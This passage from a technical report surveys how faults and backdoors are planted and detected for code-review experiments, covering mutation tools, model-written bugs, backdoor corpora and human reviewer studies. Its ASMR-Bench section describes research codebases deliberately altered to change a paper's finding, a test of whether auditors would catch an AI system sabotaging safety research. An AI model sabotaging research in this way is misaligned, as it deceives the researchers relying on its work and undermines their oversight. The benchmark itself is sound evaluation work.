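Most pairs of changes don't interact like this. Two unrelated changes in different files usually create two local faults, and a reviewer can find either one without seeing the other. Changes can also cancel out. If one lowers an item limit from 100 to 99 and the other replaces `<` with `<=`, the program still stops at the same number.

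### What CLING found

Derakhshanfar, Devroey and colleagues built CLING, a tool that tests a class by calling it through another class that uses it (*Generating Class-Level Integration Tests Using Call Site Information*, 2020). They ran it on 140 pairs of classes from five Java projects, with mutants in the class being called. For comparison, they ran EvoSuite, a leading tool that writes tests for one class at a time, on both classes in each pair. On average, 7.7% of the mutants survived all of EvoSuite's tests but not CLING's.

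One of these mutants, in the library Apache Commons Math, makes a method return `true` instead of a calculated value. EvoSuite's tests ran the changed line but didn't detect the mutant. The tests for the method's own class didn't check the returned value, and the tests for the calling class took a path where the value made no difference. CLING's test took a path where the wrong value changed the caller's own result.

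Derakhshanfar and colleagues classified ten of the operators as integration-level because they change return values or remove calls, as Delamaro and colleagues described. By their counts, these ten produced 42% of the mutants that CLING killed and EvoSuite missed. The other 58% came from ordinary operators, among them the second most productive operator overall, which reverses conditions. The type of operator is therefore a poor guide to whether a test needs both classes.

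A reviewer may be able to spot a fault from one class even when a test needs both classes to expose it. EvoSuite missed many of these mutants because its tests never ran the changed line, but someone reading the class might notice a reversed condition immediately. An experimenter could use a tool like CLING to find candidates, but would still have to check which code a reviewer needs to see to spot each one.

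CLING also exposed 25 real faults that the tests for single classes had missed, and the projects' history confirmed seven of them. In one, a constructor in the Closure compiler accepts and stores an empty value that its parent class later uses without checking. The documentation doesn't forbid the empty value, so the fault lies in the mismatch between what the constructor accepts and what the parent class requires.

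### How language models write bugs

Researchers usually have language models write bugs to train or test other models that repair code. They have tried at least four methods, three of which mostly change a single file.

The simplest method is to ask a model to insert a bug. *Tricky²* (2026) had GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model each add exactly one bug of a listed type to a program, without adding comments or changing the formatting. Each model also had to report where it had inserted the code, which makes scoring easier but records only the edit, not the evidence span.

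In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) gave a more demanding version of this task to an agent, a model that could open files, edit them and run commands. They asked for subtle bugs whose cause was far from the visible failure, and suggested edits to several files that interact in complex ways. The resulting bugs still changed only 1.3 files on average. The instructions also asked for bugs that a person could not reliably detect by reading the code, whereas a review experiment needs bugs that people can detect by reading if they see the right parts.

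Another method is to remove part of a program and have a model rewrite it. *SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) deleted the body of a function, or of every method in a class, and left the name and documentation in place. A model then wrote a replacement without seeing the original. This produced 21,804 versions of seven Python projects, and the study kept the 9,459 that failed at least one test. In one example, the replacement left out the code for handling invalid data.

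These bugs look natural. In 377 judgments, 11 people with Python experience recognized only 45% of the synthetic bugs as synthetic and were right 55% of the time overall. But the repairs changed an average of just 1.06 files. That average covers only the 1,661 bugs that a repair agent managed to fix, so the harder ones could need wider changes. Still, the model made every bug by rewriting a single function or class.

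Sonwane and colleagues also tried a less direct method, which they call FeatAdd. They asked an agent to add a feature, with related changes in at least two files, and told it not to break anything. If an existing test failed afterwards, they kept the result as a bug. The changes involved 4.2 files on average, but only 2.19 of those were existing files, and about half of the added lines were documentation. Even when a feature involves many files, the bug can depend on two lines in one of them.

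Some of the results weren't bugs. In one case, the agent added a new category to Faker, a library that generates fake data, and a test failed because it was written for the old list of categories. In another, a color contrast test failed because a contrast had improved and the stored values needed updating. A failing test shows that behavior changed, but a person still has to decide whether the new behavior is wrong.

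A fourth method is to train a model on real repairs in reverse. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 13,407 repairs from 688 projects and trained a model to turn the repaired code back into the faulty code. A second version of the model describes the change in ordinary language, and another model then makes the change without being told that it will create a bug.

Three experienced engineers compared each generated bug with a real one and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter at work. They chose the generated bug in 56% of cases for the first version and 61% for the second. The generated bugs changed about 19 lines on average, compared with 14 for the real ones. But the model edits one file at a time and has no access to linked code in other files. Chen and colleagues point out that requiring a failing test may discard realistic bugs that the existing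 tests don't cover.

### A bug can be hard to repair and easy to notice

These studies usually measure difficulty by how often a model repairs the bug. Sonwane and colleagues compared their two methods with SWE-smith, which mainly changes or rewrites individual functions, and R2E-Gym, which undoes changes that people made:

| Source of bugs | Files changed, on average | Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 | Repaired by GPT-4o | Repaired by GPT-5 |
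|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 2.6 | 63.5% | 32.8% | 68.7% |
| SWE-smith | 1.2 | 65.9% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| Asking for a bug | 1.3 | 54.6% | 13.4% | 67.8% |
| FeatAdd | 4.2 | 41.4% | 18.5% | 53.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 repaired the FeatAdd bugs least often, but GPT-4o did worse on the bugs that the agent wrote on request. Which type of bug is hardest to repair therefore depends partly on the model making the repairs.

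None of these figures measures how hard the bugs are to detect. The models received a description of what was going wrong, while a reviewer doesn't know that there is a fault. A constant with three extra zeros is easy to fix once someone reports that login sessions last six weeks, but hard to notice without that report. Conversely, a reviewer may see at once that a new feature loses data when two people save at the same time, but fixing it could take a week. An experimenter who selected bugs by repair rate could end up with bugs that need large fixes instead of ones that are hard to see.

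### Building a spanning fault

To build a fault that spans modules, the experimenter first lists the dependences between files, such as calls, imports and shared settings, and chooses some at random. The choice should ignore how the experimenter plans to split the code, because targeting links that a known split will cut is a different test. *BugGen 2.0* (2026), which inserts bugs into hardware designs, is a precedent for having ordinary algorithms choose the location and check the result while a language model writes only the local edit. An earlier workflow left more of those decisions to models, which could repeat choices that had already failed.

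Suppose the chosen link is in an online shop. Three files decide whether a parcel is too heavy for ordinary mail:

```python
# catalog.py
def item_weight(item):
    return item.weight_g

# parcel.py
from catalog import item_weight

def parcel_weight(items):
    return sum(item_weight(i) for i in items) / 1000

# rates.py
from parcel import parcel_weight

POST_LIMIT_KG = 30

def needs_courier(items):
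    return parcel_weight(items) > POST_LIMIT_KG
```

The next step is to write down what the code at each end assumes. Here, `parcel_weight` returns kilograms, and `needs_courier` relies on that. Other links may depend on the order of arguments, on whether a value can be empty, or on which function checks the user's permissions. The experimenter then breaks the agreement with a small edit that leaves each file believable:

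```diff
 # parcel.py
 def parcel_weight(items):
-    return sum(item_weight(i) for i in items) / 1000
+    return sum(item_weight(i) for i in items)
```

The function now returns grams, so the shop treats any parcel over 30 grams as too heavy for the mail. A model can write this kind of edit if it sees the files at both ends of the link. The units are in names instead of comments, so a slice that omits comments can still show them. If the units were in comments, the experiment might measure how the slicing tool prints comments.

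A test for this fault could check that two 300-gram books can go by ordinary mail. The original program calculates 0.6 kilograms and passes. The altered program compares 600 with 30 and fails. Someone should also confirm that the original result was the intended one, because a failing test doesn't show that.

Ideally, an inserted bug leaves all of the project's existing tests passing. Most teams run their tests before or during review, so they would seldom need a reviewer to find a bug that breaks one. The model-written collections instead keep a bug only if an existing test fails. For a review experiment, it is better to write a new test and hide it from the reviewers.

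The proposed evidence span consists of the return value in grams, the sum without a conversion, and the comparison with a limit in kilograms. Together they establish the fault, but the experimenter must also show that no smaller part of the span is enough.

With k locations, there are 2ᵏ − 2 smaller non-empty combinations, but checking the k that leave out just one location is enough. If any smaller combination established the fault, adding more of the evidence would not undo that, so at least one of these k would establish it too. Five locations therefore need five checks instead of 30.

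For each check, the experimenter tries to write a reasonable version of the missing code that would make everything else correct. If that is possible, the remaining code doesn't establish the fault. It works for all three parts of this example:

- Without `catalog.py`, the item weights could already be in kilograms.
- Without `parcel.py`, the missing function could convert grams to kilograms.
- Without `rates.py`, the code that uses the total could expect grams.

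This is similar to how Risse and colleagues tested functions labelled secure, except that they invented surrounding code that would make a function vulnerable.

The experimenter also has to look for other evidence in the codebase. If `labels.py` prints the same total followed by "kg", a reviewer could establish the fault from that file instead of `rates.py`. Both sets of locations then count as evidence spans. The edit may also leave clues. For example, if the original code divided by `GRAMS_PER_KG`, removing the division might leave that constant unused in `parcel.py`. The experimenter can check for such clues by giving a few people or models each file alone, in both faulty and clean copies. If they suspect the actual fault more often in the faulty copy, the edit needs more work.

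The fault's record should include the number of files in the evidence span, the dependence distance and the boundary type. Dependence distance can be defined as the number of dependences on the shortest path between the two most distant pieces of evidence. Here the distance is two, because the total depends on the item's weight and the comparison depends on the total.

The boundary type describes how information crosses between files. Derakhshanfar and colleagues cite a classification with four types: a call, an argument, shared data, and an external device that both parts use. Return values, inheritance and configuration files are sensible additions for code review. The planted faults should cover several types, because a slicing tool that easily follows a return value may lose track of a value in a configuration file.

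Each spanning fault also needs a matched local fault. It would be tempting to plant another unit mistake in a single line, such as `item.weight_g > POST_LIMIT_KG`, but that would be much easier to see because both units are side by side. A closer match is the same fault with all three functions in one file:

| | Spanning version | Local version |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the evidence span | 3 | 1 |
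| Files edited to create the fault | 1 | 1 |
| Dependence distance | 2 | 2 |
| Boundary type | Return value | None |
| Test that fails | Two 300-gram books can go by mail | The same |

The oracle view is the same for both versions except for file names and imports. If reviewers working file by file find the local version more often, the file boundaries are probably the reason, rather than the difficulty of the mistake.

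Moving functions isn't always practical in a large codebase, because it can change many imports and affect how a clustering tool groups the files. The alternative is to plant a similar mistake elsewhere, with its evidence spread over several functions in one file. The experimenter should then check that reviewers find the two faults about equally often in the oracle view.

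## Backdoors planted by people and by models

The weight mistake in the online shop affects every customer, so anyone who tests the feature with two ordinary books will expose it. A backdoor does nothing unusual until someone supplies its trigger. The project's own tests pass, and most new tests would too unless the tester already knew the trigger, so reviewers have to catch the backdoor themselves.

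In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon divide a backdoor into four parts. The input source is where the trigger comes from, such as a login form. The trigger is the condition that sets the backdoor off, the payload is the code that then runs, and the privileged state is the access the attacker gains. A backdoor is working functionality that its author planned and its users don't know about, whereas exploiting an ordinary vulnerability means forcing the program into a state that nobody planned. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes may therefore find none, and also has to ask why the code is there.

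A backdoor's evidence span depends on what counts as detecting it. Thomas and Francillon count a backdoor as detected only when an analyst has found the trigger, the payload and the connection between them, but a code reviewer could object much earlier. The payload of the vsFTPd backdoor is a function that opens a network port and gives a command shell to whoever connects. A file-transfer server has no reason to do that, so a reviewer could reject the function without seeing the username check that triggers it. Because the same backdoor can be local under a lenient scoring rule and spanning under a strict one, the experimenter has to choose the rule before recording the spans. Neither rule should require proof of intent, because an attacker can also plant an exploitable bug and later call it a mistake.

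### The ROSARUM corpus

In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor detector on ROSARUM, a corpus they assembled from seven authentic and ten synthetic backdoors. No tool for planting backdoors automatically existed at the time. To find the authentic ones, they followed up 15 reports of real backdoors. They excluded four because no sample survived, two because they depended on old devices and wouldn't run elsewhere, and one because it turned out to be harmless. They also excluded the XZ Utils backdoor because tools that test a program by running it could not trigger it in a reasonable time. Four of the remaining seven came from router firmware, and the others were the PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd backdoors.

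ROSA's developers asked a researcher who had not helped build ROSA to plant nine of the ten synthetic backdoors in a standard set of test programs, including image libraries, a database and a PDF reader. Several of these backdoors let anyone who knows the trigger run commands on the machine. The developers then searched for the nine without knowing how they worked. They did know about the tenth, because it was the paper's own worked example, a fixed password that the Unix tool `sudo` always accepts.

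Having different people plant the backdoors and build the detection tools stops the builders from planting only what their tool can find. Some bias remained, because the choice of authentic backdoors favored tools that run the program. A person reading source code doesn't need to trigger a backdoor to find it, so a review experiment could include XZ Utils.

Each item consists of the safe source code and two patches. One patch adds the backdoor, and the other instead adds markers that print a fixed message whenever an input would have triggered the backdoor. This ground-truth version let Kokkonis and colleagues tell why a search had failed. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs. The other 24 failed because ROSA never generated an input that triggered the backdoor. Whenever it did generate one, it flagged the result as suspicious.

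The marked version records only what happens when the program runs, so someone would still have to work out each backdoor's evidence span for a review experiment. The safe and backdoored versions could serve as the clean and faulty copies, but if they differ only in the backdoor, a pull request containing that difference will show reviewers nothing else. The experimenter should put the backdoor inside a real change and give other reviewers the same change without it.

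### How Lily compares two versions

Lily, a later detector by most of the same team, looks for backdoors in changes to a program. It records the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. The set of system call types in one run is that run's profile.

Lily first runs the new version on inputs saved from earlier tests and records the profiles as a baseline of normal behavior. It then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. If an input produces a profile outside the baseline, Lily runs the old version on the same input. If the old version produces the same profile, the change isn't responsible and Lily ignores the profile. Otherwise, it raises an alarm and highlights the changed lines most closely connected with the unusual requests.

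Both comparisons are necessary. A legitimate new feature can make the program behave differently from its old version, but the saved inputs will often exercise that feature too, so its profile becomes part of the baseline. When Kokkonis and colleagues used only the baseline, 14% of runs on harmless commits raised a false alarm, compared with 10% when they used only the old version and 0.2% when they used both.

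They tested Lily on 13 of the ROSARUM programs, leaving out the router software because its source history wasn't available. They planted each backdoor both in a single commit and in releases that Linux distributions had shipped, then ran Lily 20 times on each altered version. By then the team had published the corpus, so this test was not blind in the way ROSA's had been.

| | Single commits | Whole releases |
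|---|---|---|
| Backdoored versions | 13 | 50 |
| Runs that caught the backdoor | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| The same, without ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile | 190 of 200 (95%) | 731 of 760 (96%) |
| Harmless changes | 432 | 50 |
| Runs with a false alarm | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |
| The same, without libsndfile | 17 of 7,920 (0.2%) | 3 of 920 (0.3%) |

Lily caught every backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs. But backdoors are rare, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% can produce mostly false alarms. If one commit in 10,000 contained a backdoor, Lily would raise about 22 false alarms for each backdoor it caught. Checking them might still be quick, because its reports highlighted an average of 12 lines or fewer for each program.

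### Large changes and small ones

Backdoors may be harder to find in larger changes, but size alone doesn't explain the drop from 90% to 83%. Three programs account for 143 of the 172 missed detections in releases. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute these misses to the programs' old releases, whose harnesses (the code that feeds test inputs to a program) were still at an early stage. Lily did about equally well on commits and releases in the other ten programs, though leaving out the weakest three would not be a fair way to judge it overall. Of the 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from two releases of one sound library.

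Comparing code with the old version produces more false alarms when the change is larger. When Lily used only this comparison, false alarms rose from 10% of runs on commits to 58% on releases, because a release contains many legitimate changes. Large merges in PHP caused 12 of the 17 false alarms on commits.

In all these tests, Lily ran the complete program, and only the amount of changed code varied. The results therefore can't show what happens when a reviewer receives only part of the code.

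AIxCC, a two-year US competition for automated security systems, also varied the amount of code to examine. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), experts wrote the competition's vulnerabilities by hand to resemble real ones. Systems had to analyze the whole codebase in full mode, while in delta mode they received a set of changes that had introduced the vulnerability.

*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that found 36 of 40 vulnerabilities from the final, seven more than the winning team. Its successful searches averaged 12 minutes and $19.40 in delta mode, compared with 18 minutes and $35.20 in full mode. Knowing which code had changed probably helped, but the two modes were tested on different vulnerabilities, so some of the difference could come from how hard those were. The system also ran the programs, as Lily does, so its score doesn't measure how well anyone can find these vulnerabilities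 by reading the code.

### Why running the program can't replace reading a slice

Lily's results, like those of the fuzzers run on LAVA's bugs, don't depend on how the source code is divided for review. Its 90% figure therefore can't be used to estimate what reviewers would find in slices, clusters or whole files.

Lily also checks for a narrower range of problems than a reviewer does. With the 42-day session limit, for example, the program lets in someone who returns after five days and shows them the usual page. It makes the same kinds of system calls as it would for a valid session, so the profile would be normal and Lily would raise no alert. A slice from the comparison in `gate.py` would show the mismatch between seconds and milliseconds.

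A lack of warnings is also no evidence that code that didn't run is safe. In a sample of 337 commits that changed code, the tests reached about 32% of the changed lines on average. A reviewer can read the rest if those lines are in one of the review units. Lily is also designed to check new changes, so it would miss a backdoor that was already in the program when a team started using Lily.

Running code and reading it could work well together. The main difficulty with slicing is choosing the criterion, and a Lily alarm provides one because it identifies the line that made the unusual request. A backward slice from that line could show the reviewer the code that leads to it, including unchanged code that Lily's short report omits.

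Tools can also look for backdoors without running the program, but their published scores are limited evidence about source review. Stringer, an older tool that searches compiled programs for suspicious fixed text, found 4 of the 17 ROSARUM backdoors and flagged an average of 308 pieces of text per program for people to check.

Language models do better than a text search. In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, models from late 2025 and early 2026 used reverse-engineering tools to look for backdoors that Quesma had added to servers and other network software. Gemini 3.1 Pro located 49% of the backdoors but also flagged 17% of the clean programs. A version of GPT-5.2 found 46% with no false alarms. The models had no source code, so they worked without comments or the division into files that a decomposition scheme would use.

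### Sabotaged research code

ASMR-Bench (2026) tests whether reviewers would notice if an AI system sabotaged safety research. It includes nine machine-learning research codebases, each with an honest version that reproduces a paper's main finding and one or two altered versions that produce a different finding. In one altered version, a smaller training set and different test subjects make the reported effect disappear. These alterations are sabotage rather than backdoors, because they have no trigger and give nobody access.

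In each audit, a person or model received a paper and its codebase, which had a 50% chance of having been altered. The auditor estimated the probability of sabotage and ranked five possible fixes. The top-1 fix rate is the share of altered codebases for which the first-ranked fix was right.

The probabilities are scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen altered codebase gets a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose an auditor gives three altered codebases 90%, 70% and 40%, and three honest ones 60%, 30% and 20%. The altered codebase has the higher probability in eight of the nine possible pairs of one altered and one honest codebase, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

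| Who made the alterations | Who audited | AUROC | First fix right | One of five fixes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People | People with a model's help | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The best result from any model | 0.80 | 68% | 73% |

The people had two hours for each audit, including 15 minutes to read the paper, and also received an audit by GPT-5.2. They said they relied heavily on models to understand the code, so their row doesn't show what people can do alone. The four-point gap in the top-1 fix rate is less than one item, because nine codebases with one or two altered versions each make at most 18 items.

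The difference in AUROC is larger, but some of it may come from combining people with different rating habits. Suppose one auditor gives an altered codebase 80% and an honest one 70%, and a second gives 40% and 30%. Each ranks their own pair correctly, but in the combined results the second auditor's altered codebase scores below the first auditor's honest one, so the AUROC falls to 0.75. ASMR-Bench reports that people did differ in this way, which lowered their AUROC, whereas each model was fairly consistent with itself.

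AUROC also doesn't measure where an auditor sets the threshold between honest and altered code. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave probabilities of alteration below 50%, even when it had proposed the correct fix. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors usually gave probabilities above 50%, partly because honest research code also contains bugs and odd decisions. A team that acted on every probability above 50% would miss many of Claude's correct suspicions and investigate a lot of honest code flagged by the other auditors. To choose a threshold, the team would need to know the detection and false-alarm rates at each possible threshold.

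### Code errors and design choices

The auditors found errors in code or mathematics much more easily than questionable design choices. For the code errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro's five proposed fixes nearly always included the right one. For four of the design alterations, every auditor's top-5 fix rate was below 20%. An overall fix rate of 42% therefore depends heavily on how many items of each kind the collection contains.

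The two kinds may also respond differently to splitting. A reviewer can spot a formula with the wrong sign from a few lines, but may need the paper to know that a training set of 1,000 examples should have 10,000. The paper is then part of the evidence span but not the codebase, so no slice, cluster or set of source files would contain it. An experimenter should either give the paper to every reviewer or record the item as one that no scheme could make co-visible. ASMR-Bench gave auditors the whole codebase each time, so its results can't show whether splitting reduces detection more for one kind than the other.

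### Human-made and model-made test items

In ASMR-Bench, Claude's alterations were about as hard to tell from honest code as the human-made ones, but much easier to locate and fix. If reviewers can locate a model-made fault from a small part of the code, an experiment that used only such faults could underestimate the harm from splitting. ASMR-Bench is too small to settle this, and it doesn't compare people and models making the same kind of alteration in the same place.

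*RTLReviewBench* (2026) controls the comparison better, though it compares model-written bugs with mutants. Twelve models reviewed 42 hardware designs, each in a correct version, one with a model-written bug and one with a mutant. They missed the model-written bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the mutant in 9 of 504. The paper suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, whereas a model-written bug is part of code generated to look right.

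The reviewers also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs, so part of their high detection rate may come from rejecting designs too readily. Errors in the tests had an even larger effect. At first, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one specially trained generator, partly because of faulty tests. The team then audited the tests.

Comparisons of how often models can repair bugs don't put all the human-made ones on one side. Chen and colleagues gave four models bugs from several sources:

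| Source of bugs | Share repaired, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, real bugs from public projects | 70% to 97% |
| DeepSWE, tasks designed by human experts | 24% to 63% |
| Chen's model that writes the bug directly | 32% to 48% |
| Chen's model that first describes the bug in words | 17% to 37% |

The models repaired the two human-made collections at very different rates, and both of Chen's models produced bugs that were harder to repair than the real ones. The rates for SWE-bench Verified may be high partly because the models saw those bugs and their fixes in training, as both have been public for years. A reviewer might still notice a bug that the models rarely repair.

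It may be more useful to check how varied the bugs are. Sonwane and colleagues sorted bugs by type and found that an agent told to insert a bug mostly produced two kinds: inconsistent stored information, and accidental changes to data that other code was using. Bugs that the agent introduced by accident while adding features were spread over more types, much like those in code that people had edited. Reviewers who see dozens of requested bugs could learn to look for the two common kinds, which would raise their detection rate regardless of how the experimenter split the code.

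Training a model on real repairs seems to reduce the repetition. When Chen and colleagues generated 200 bugs per file, 88% of the usable ones were still distinct. But different edits can share the same evidence span, and a model that edits one file at a time may keep inserting faults that a reviewer can see in that file. To compare human-made and model-made faults fairly, an experimenter could choose a link between files and then ask both a person and a model to break it.

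## Experiments with human reviewers

Researchers have tested slices, separated pull requests and automatically grouped changes on human reviewers, mostly students. In most of these experiments, reviewers did about as well with the smaller parts as with the usual view, or better. But they either looked for faults inside a single file or could open the rest of the project. The results therefore show how well people read smaller units, but we can infer little from them about splits that hide some of the evidence from the reviewer.

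### Slices of single methods

*On the Effects of Program Slicing for Vulnerability Detection during Code Inspection*, by Papotti, Tuma and Massacci (2025), reports an experiment run from 2017 to 2023 with 236 master's students from security courses. The students looked for vulnerable lines in original or sliced versions of Java files from Apache Tomcat. The files contained four types of vulnerability: injection, where an attacker's input runs as a command; broken access control, where users can do things they have no permission for; security misconfiguration; and cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser. The researchers balanced the students across eight treatments, one for each vulnerability type in original or sliced form.

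Students with slices were more likely than those with original files to find at least one vulnerable line, whether scoring required the exact line (δ = 0) or accepted a line up to three away (δ = 3). Among the students who found something, the two groups found statistically equivalent numbers of lines at δ = 0. At δ = 3, slices helped students find more, though lucky guesses could explain some of that gain.

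The equivalence at δ = 0 is easy to misread because it leaves out everyone who found nothing. Suppose 60 of 100 students find something in slices and 40 of 100 do in whole files, and the successful students in each group find three lines on average. The average over all students is then 1.8 lines with slices and 1.2 with whole files. The successful students in the two groups may also differ in skill. If whole files are harder, mainly the stronger students may find anything in them.

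Papotti, Tuma and Massacci gave the slicing algorithm the correct starting line every time, so that a badly chosen slicing criterion couldn't affect the results. This is a sensible way to find out whether people read slices better than files, but it removes the main difficulty of slicing new code. Let s be the detection rate with a correctly chosen slice, f the rate with the whole file, and q the chance of choosing a criterion whose slice contains the evidence. If reviewers find nothing when the criterion is wrong, their overall rate with slices is q × s. Slicing then breaks even when

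q = f / s

If detection rates were, hypothetically, 60% for slices and 40% for whole files, a team would have to choose a useful slicing criterion two times out of three to match whole-file review.

Starting a slice from the vulnerable line may also reveal part of the answer, because the slice then contains mostly code connected with the vulnerability. A student who marks almost any part of it has a fair chance of being close. All eight treatments included a vulnerability, so there were no slices without one, made from equally plausible starting lines, to use as a check.

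The slices also stayed inside one method. The researchers wanted them short enough for people to read, so they used a variant of thin slicing that doesn't follow calls. For the 42-day session limit, such a slice from the comparison in `gate.py` would contain a single line:

```python
return session_age(session) <= MAX_SESSION_AGE
```

It doesn't show the unit of the age or the value of the limit. The original `gate.py` doesn't either, so a student would lack the evidence in both conditions. The experiment therefore measured how often people notice a fault visible in the code they are given, and could not have detected a loss caused by splitting up the evidence.

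A slice can also leave out code that a developer needs to understand a fault within one file. Badihi and Rubin (2026), in *CoReX*, asked 55 experienced developers what they need to see when a program that used to work stops working. In one example, a program determines the format of a date whose year is `003`. The old version uses the short format only for two-digit years, and the new version uses it for any year with fewer than four digits. An existing slicing tool runs both versions and keeps only the statements that behave differently. The line that sets the year to `003` does the same thing in both runs, so the tool drops it. The developer sees the changed condition but not the value that makes it fail.

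Most of the developers (84%) considered this kind of context highly relevant, and Badihi and Rubin's own tool keeps more of it. Its slices averaged 665 statements, compared with 207 for the existing tool with the shortest slices, and better matched the developers' choice of relevant statements (93% agreement, compared with 74%). The comparison favors the new tool because the same developers' answers had guided its design. The developers were also explaining a known failure, whereas a reviewer doesn't know which value will matter and may need even more context.

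### One pull request or two

Splitting a change keeps every line the same and changes only which lines reviewers see together. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested how splitting affects review with 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. The reviewers worked on JPacman, a Java arcade game with about 3,000 lines of code. Each reviewer first added three small features to the game to get to know it.

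The reviewers examined a change of about 100 lines in seven files. It programmed the behavior of one enemy and moved a method from the separate enemy classes into their parent class. The researchers planted three functional defects in it. Half of the reviewers received the change as one pull request, and the other half received it as two, one for the new behavior and one for the moved method. All of them could open the rest of the project in GitHub and had no time limit.

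| Totals for 14 reviewers | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

Reviewers found an average of 1.43 defects (48%) in the combined change and 1.21 (40%) in the separated one, so retention was 85%. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a serious loss. Given how much individual reviewers varied, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.79 fewer defects per reviewer to 0.37 more, so separating the change might have reduced detections by 55% or increased them by about a quarter.

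With the same variation between reviewers, an experiment would need about 107 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of one fifth. But more reviewers would not make up for the small number of defects. Only one participant detected the third defect, so Di Biase and colleagues left it out of their timing analysis, and nearly all the evidence comes from the other two.

The drop in false alarms is the clearest result. The published averages fit six reviewers of the combined change raising one false alarm each, and one reviewer of the separated change doing so. Pairing every reviewer in one group with every reviewer in the other gives 196 pairs. The reviewer of the combined change raised more false alarms in 78 of those pairs and fewer in 8. The difference as a share of all pairs is

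(78 − 8) / 196 = 0.36

Di Biase and colleagues describe the effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.36, as medium. The evidence is still thin because they tested defects, false alarms and suggestions without correcting for multiple comparisons. The Holm–Bonferroni correction would require the smallest of the three p-values to be below 0.017, and 0.03 is not.

Screen recordings showed that all but three reviewers of the separated changes repeatedly looked for context, for example by following a chain of method calls or opening the complete file. They found 13 of their 17 defects after doing so, compared with 12 of 20 for reviewers of the combined change. Di Biase and colleagues think this difference is the main reason reviewers of the separated changes raised fewer false alarms. That may be right, but reviewers of the combined change had also looked for context before raising three of their six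 false alarms.

The experiment provides limited evidence about splitting a codebase because the same person reviewed both pull requests and could open any file to check a suspicion. Reviewers could therefore look for the rest of a defect if it depended on code in both. They can't do this in an audit that gives each part to a different person, and neither can a model when a call contains only one slice. Di Biase and colleagues also don't record how much code a reviewer needed to see to establish each defect, and a change to seven files can easily contain three faults that can each be found without looking at the other files.

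### Sorting changes automatically

In the JPacman experiment, the researchers decided by hand which lines belonged together. Tools can do this too, by clustering the parts of a change instead of the modules of a codebase. In *Helping Developers Help Themselves* (2015), Barnett, Bird and colleagues describe ClusterChanges, a tool they built at Microsoft. It starts from the separate regions that differ between the old and new versions of the files, and links two regions if any of these conditions holds:

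- Both are in the same method.
- One changes the definition of a method, field or type, and the other changes a place that uses it.
- Both change a use of the same element, whose definition is in the changed files but has not itself changed.

The tool then groups all regions connected by a chain of these links. If region A is linked to B and B to C, all three form one group, even if A and C are unrelated.

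Barnett and colleagues ran the tool on 1,000 randomly selected changes to Microsoft Office 2013. After they excluded groups that lay within a single method or consisted of one isolated region, 45% of the changes had exactly one group and nearly 42% had more than one. They then showed 20 developers how the tool had divided their own changes, and 16 agreed that the groups were complete and independent of each other. These developers were not looking for faults and already knew how the parts of their changes fit together, so the study did not test whether the groups help a reviewer find faults.

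The tool also missed some links between edits, such as when one method replaces another inherited from a parent class. Barnett and colleagues found that when the tool split a change into many groups, recognizing such links would often have let it combine groups. Without the link between those methods, the tool could show the reviewer a new time limit in a parent class and a changed one in its subclass as unrelated edits.

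Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, also had people review the groups their tool produced. Tao and Kim inspected 453 changes to four open-source Java projects and found that 78 (17%) dealt with more than one issue. Their tool groups changed lines if the edits are all formatting, if one line depends on another, or if the edits follow a similar pattern, such as the same edit in five places. They call each group a "change-slice" and use program slicing to find the dependences, but the scheme is closer to clustering because a group contains only changed lines and has no slicing criterion chosen by a reviewer.

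The pattern rule groups similar edits that clustering by dependence alone could separate. For example, one change to a mathematics library made five methods return a copy of an array instead of the array itself, so that callers could no longer corrupt it. None of the five changed lines depends on another, but a reviewer who sees them together can check that the edit is consistent and perhaps notice a sixth method that needs it.

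The tool divided 54 of the 78 changes exactly as three people had agreed to divide them by hand. Tao and Kim chose 12 of those 54 for an experiment with 18 computer science students. Each student reviewed six changes as a list of files and the other six as a list of groups, with the two sets swapped for half of the students. The changes averaged 38 lines.

| | By file | By group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7.94 | 9.40 |
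| Median score | 7.75 | 10.5 |
| Average time | 35.9 minutes | 40.6 minutes |

Scores were 18% higher with groups (one-sided p = 0.01), but there was no sign that grouping saved time. Tao and Kim suggest that the students needed extra time to get used to an unfamiliar view.

These are scores for understanding, however, not detection rates. Most of the questions asked what a change was for, where it took effect or how its parts were alike. One did ask directly whether anything in the change was problematic. It concerned the build tool Ant, where a developer had renamed a parameter:

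```diff
-public void setForce(boolean force) {
+public void setForce(boolean forceOverwrite) {
     this.forceOverwrite = force;
 }
```

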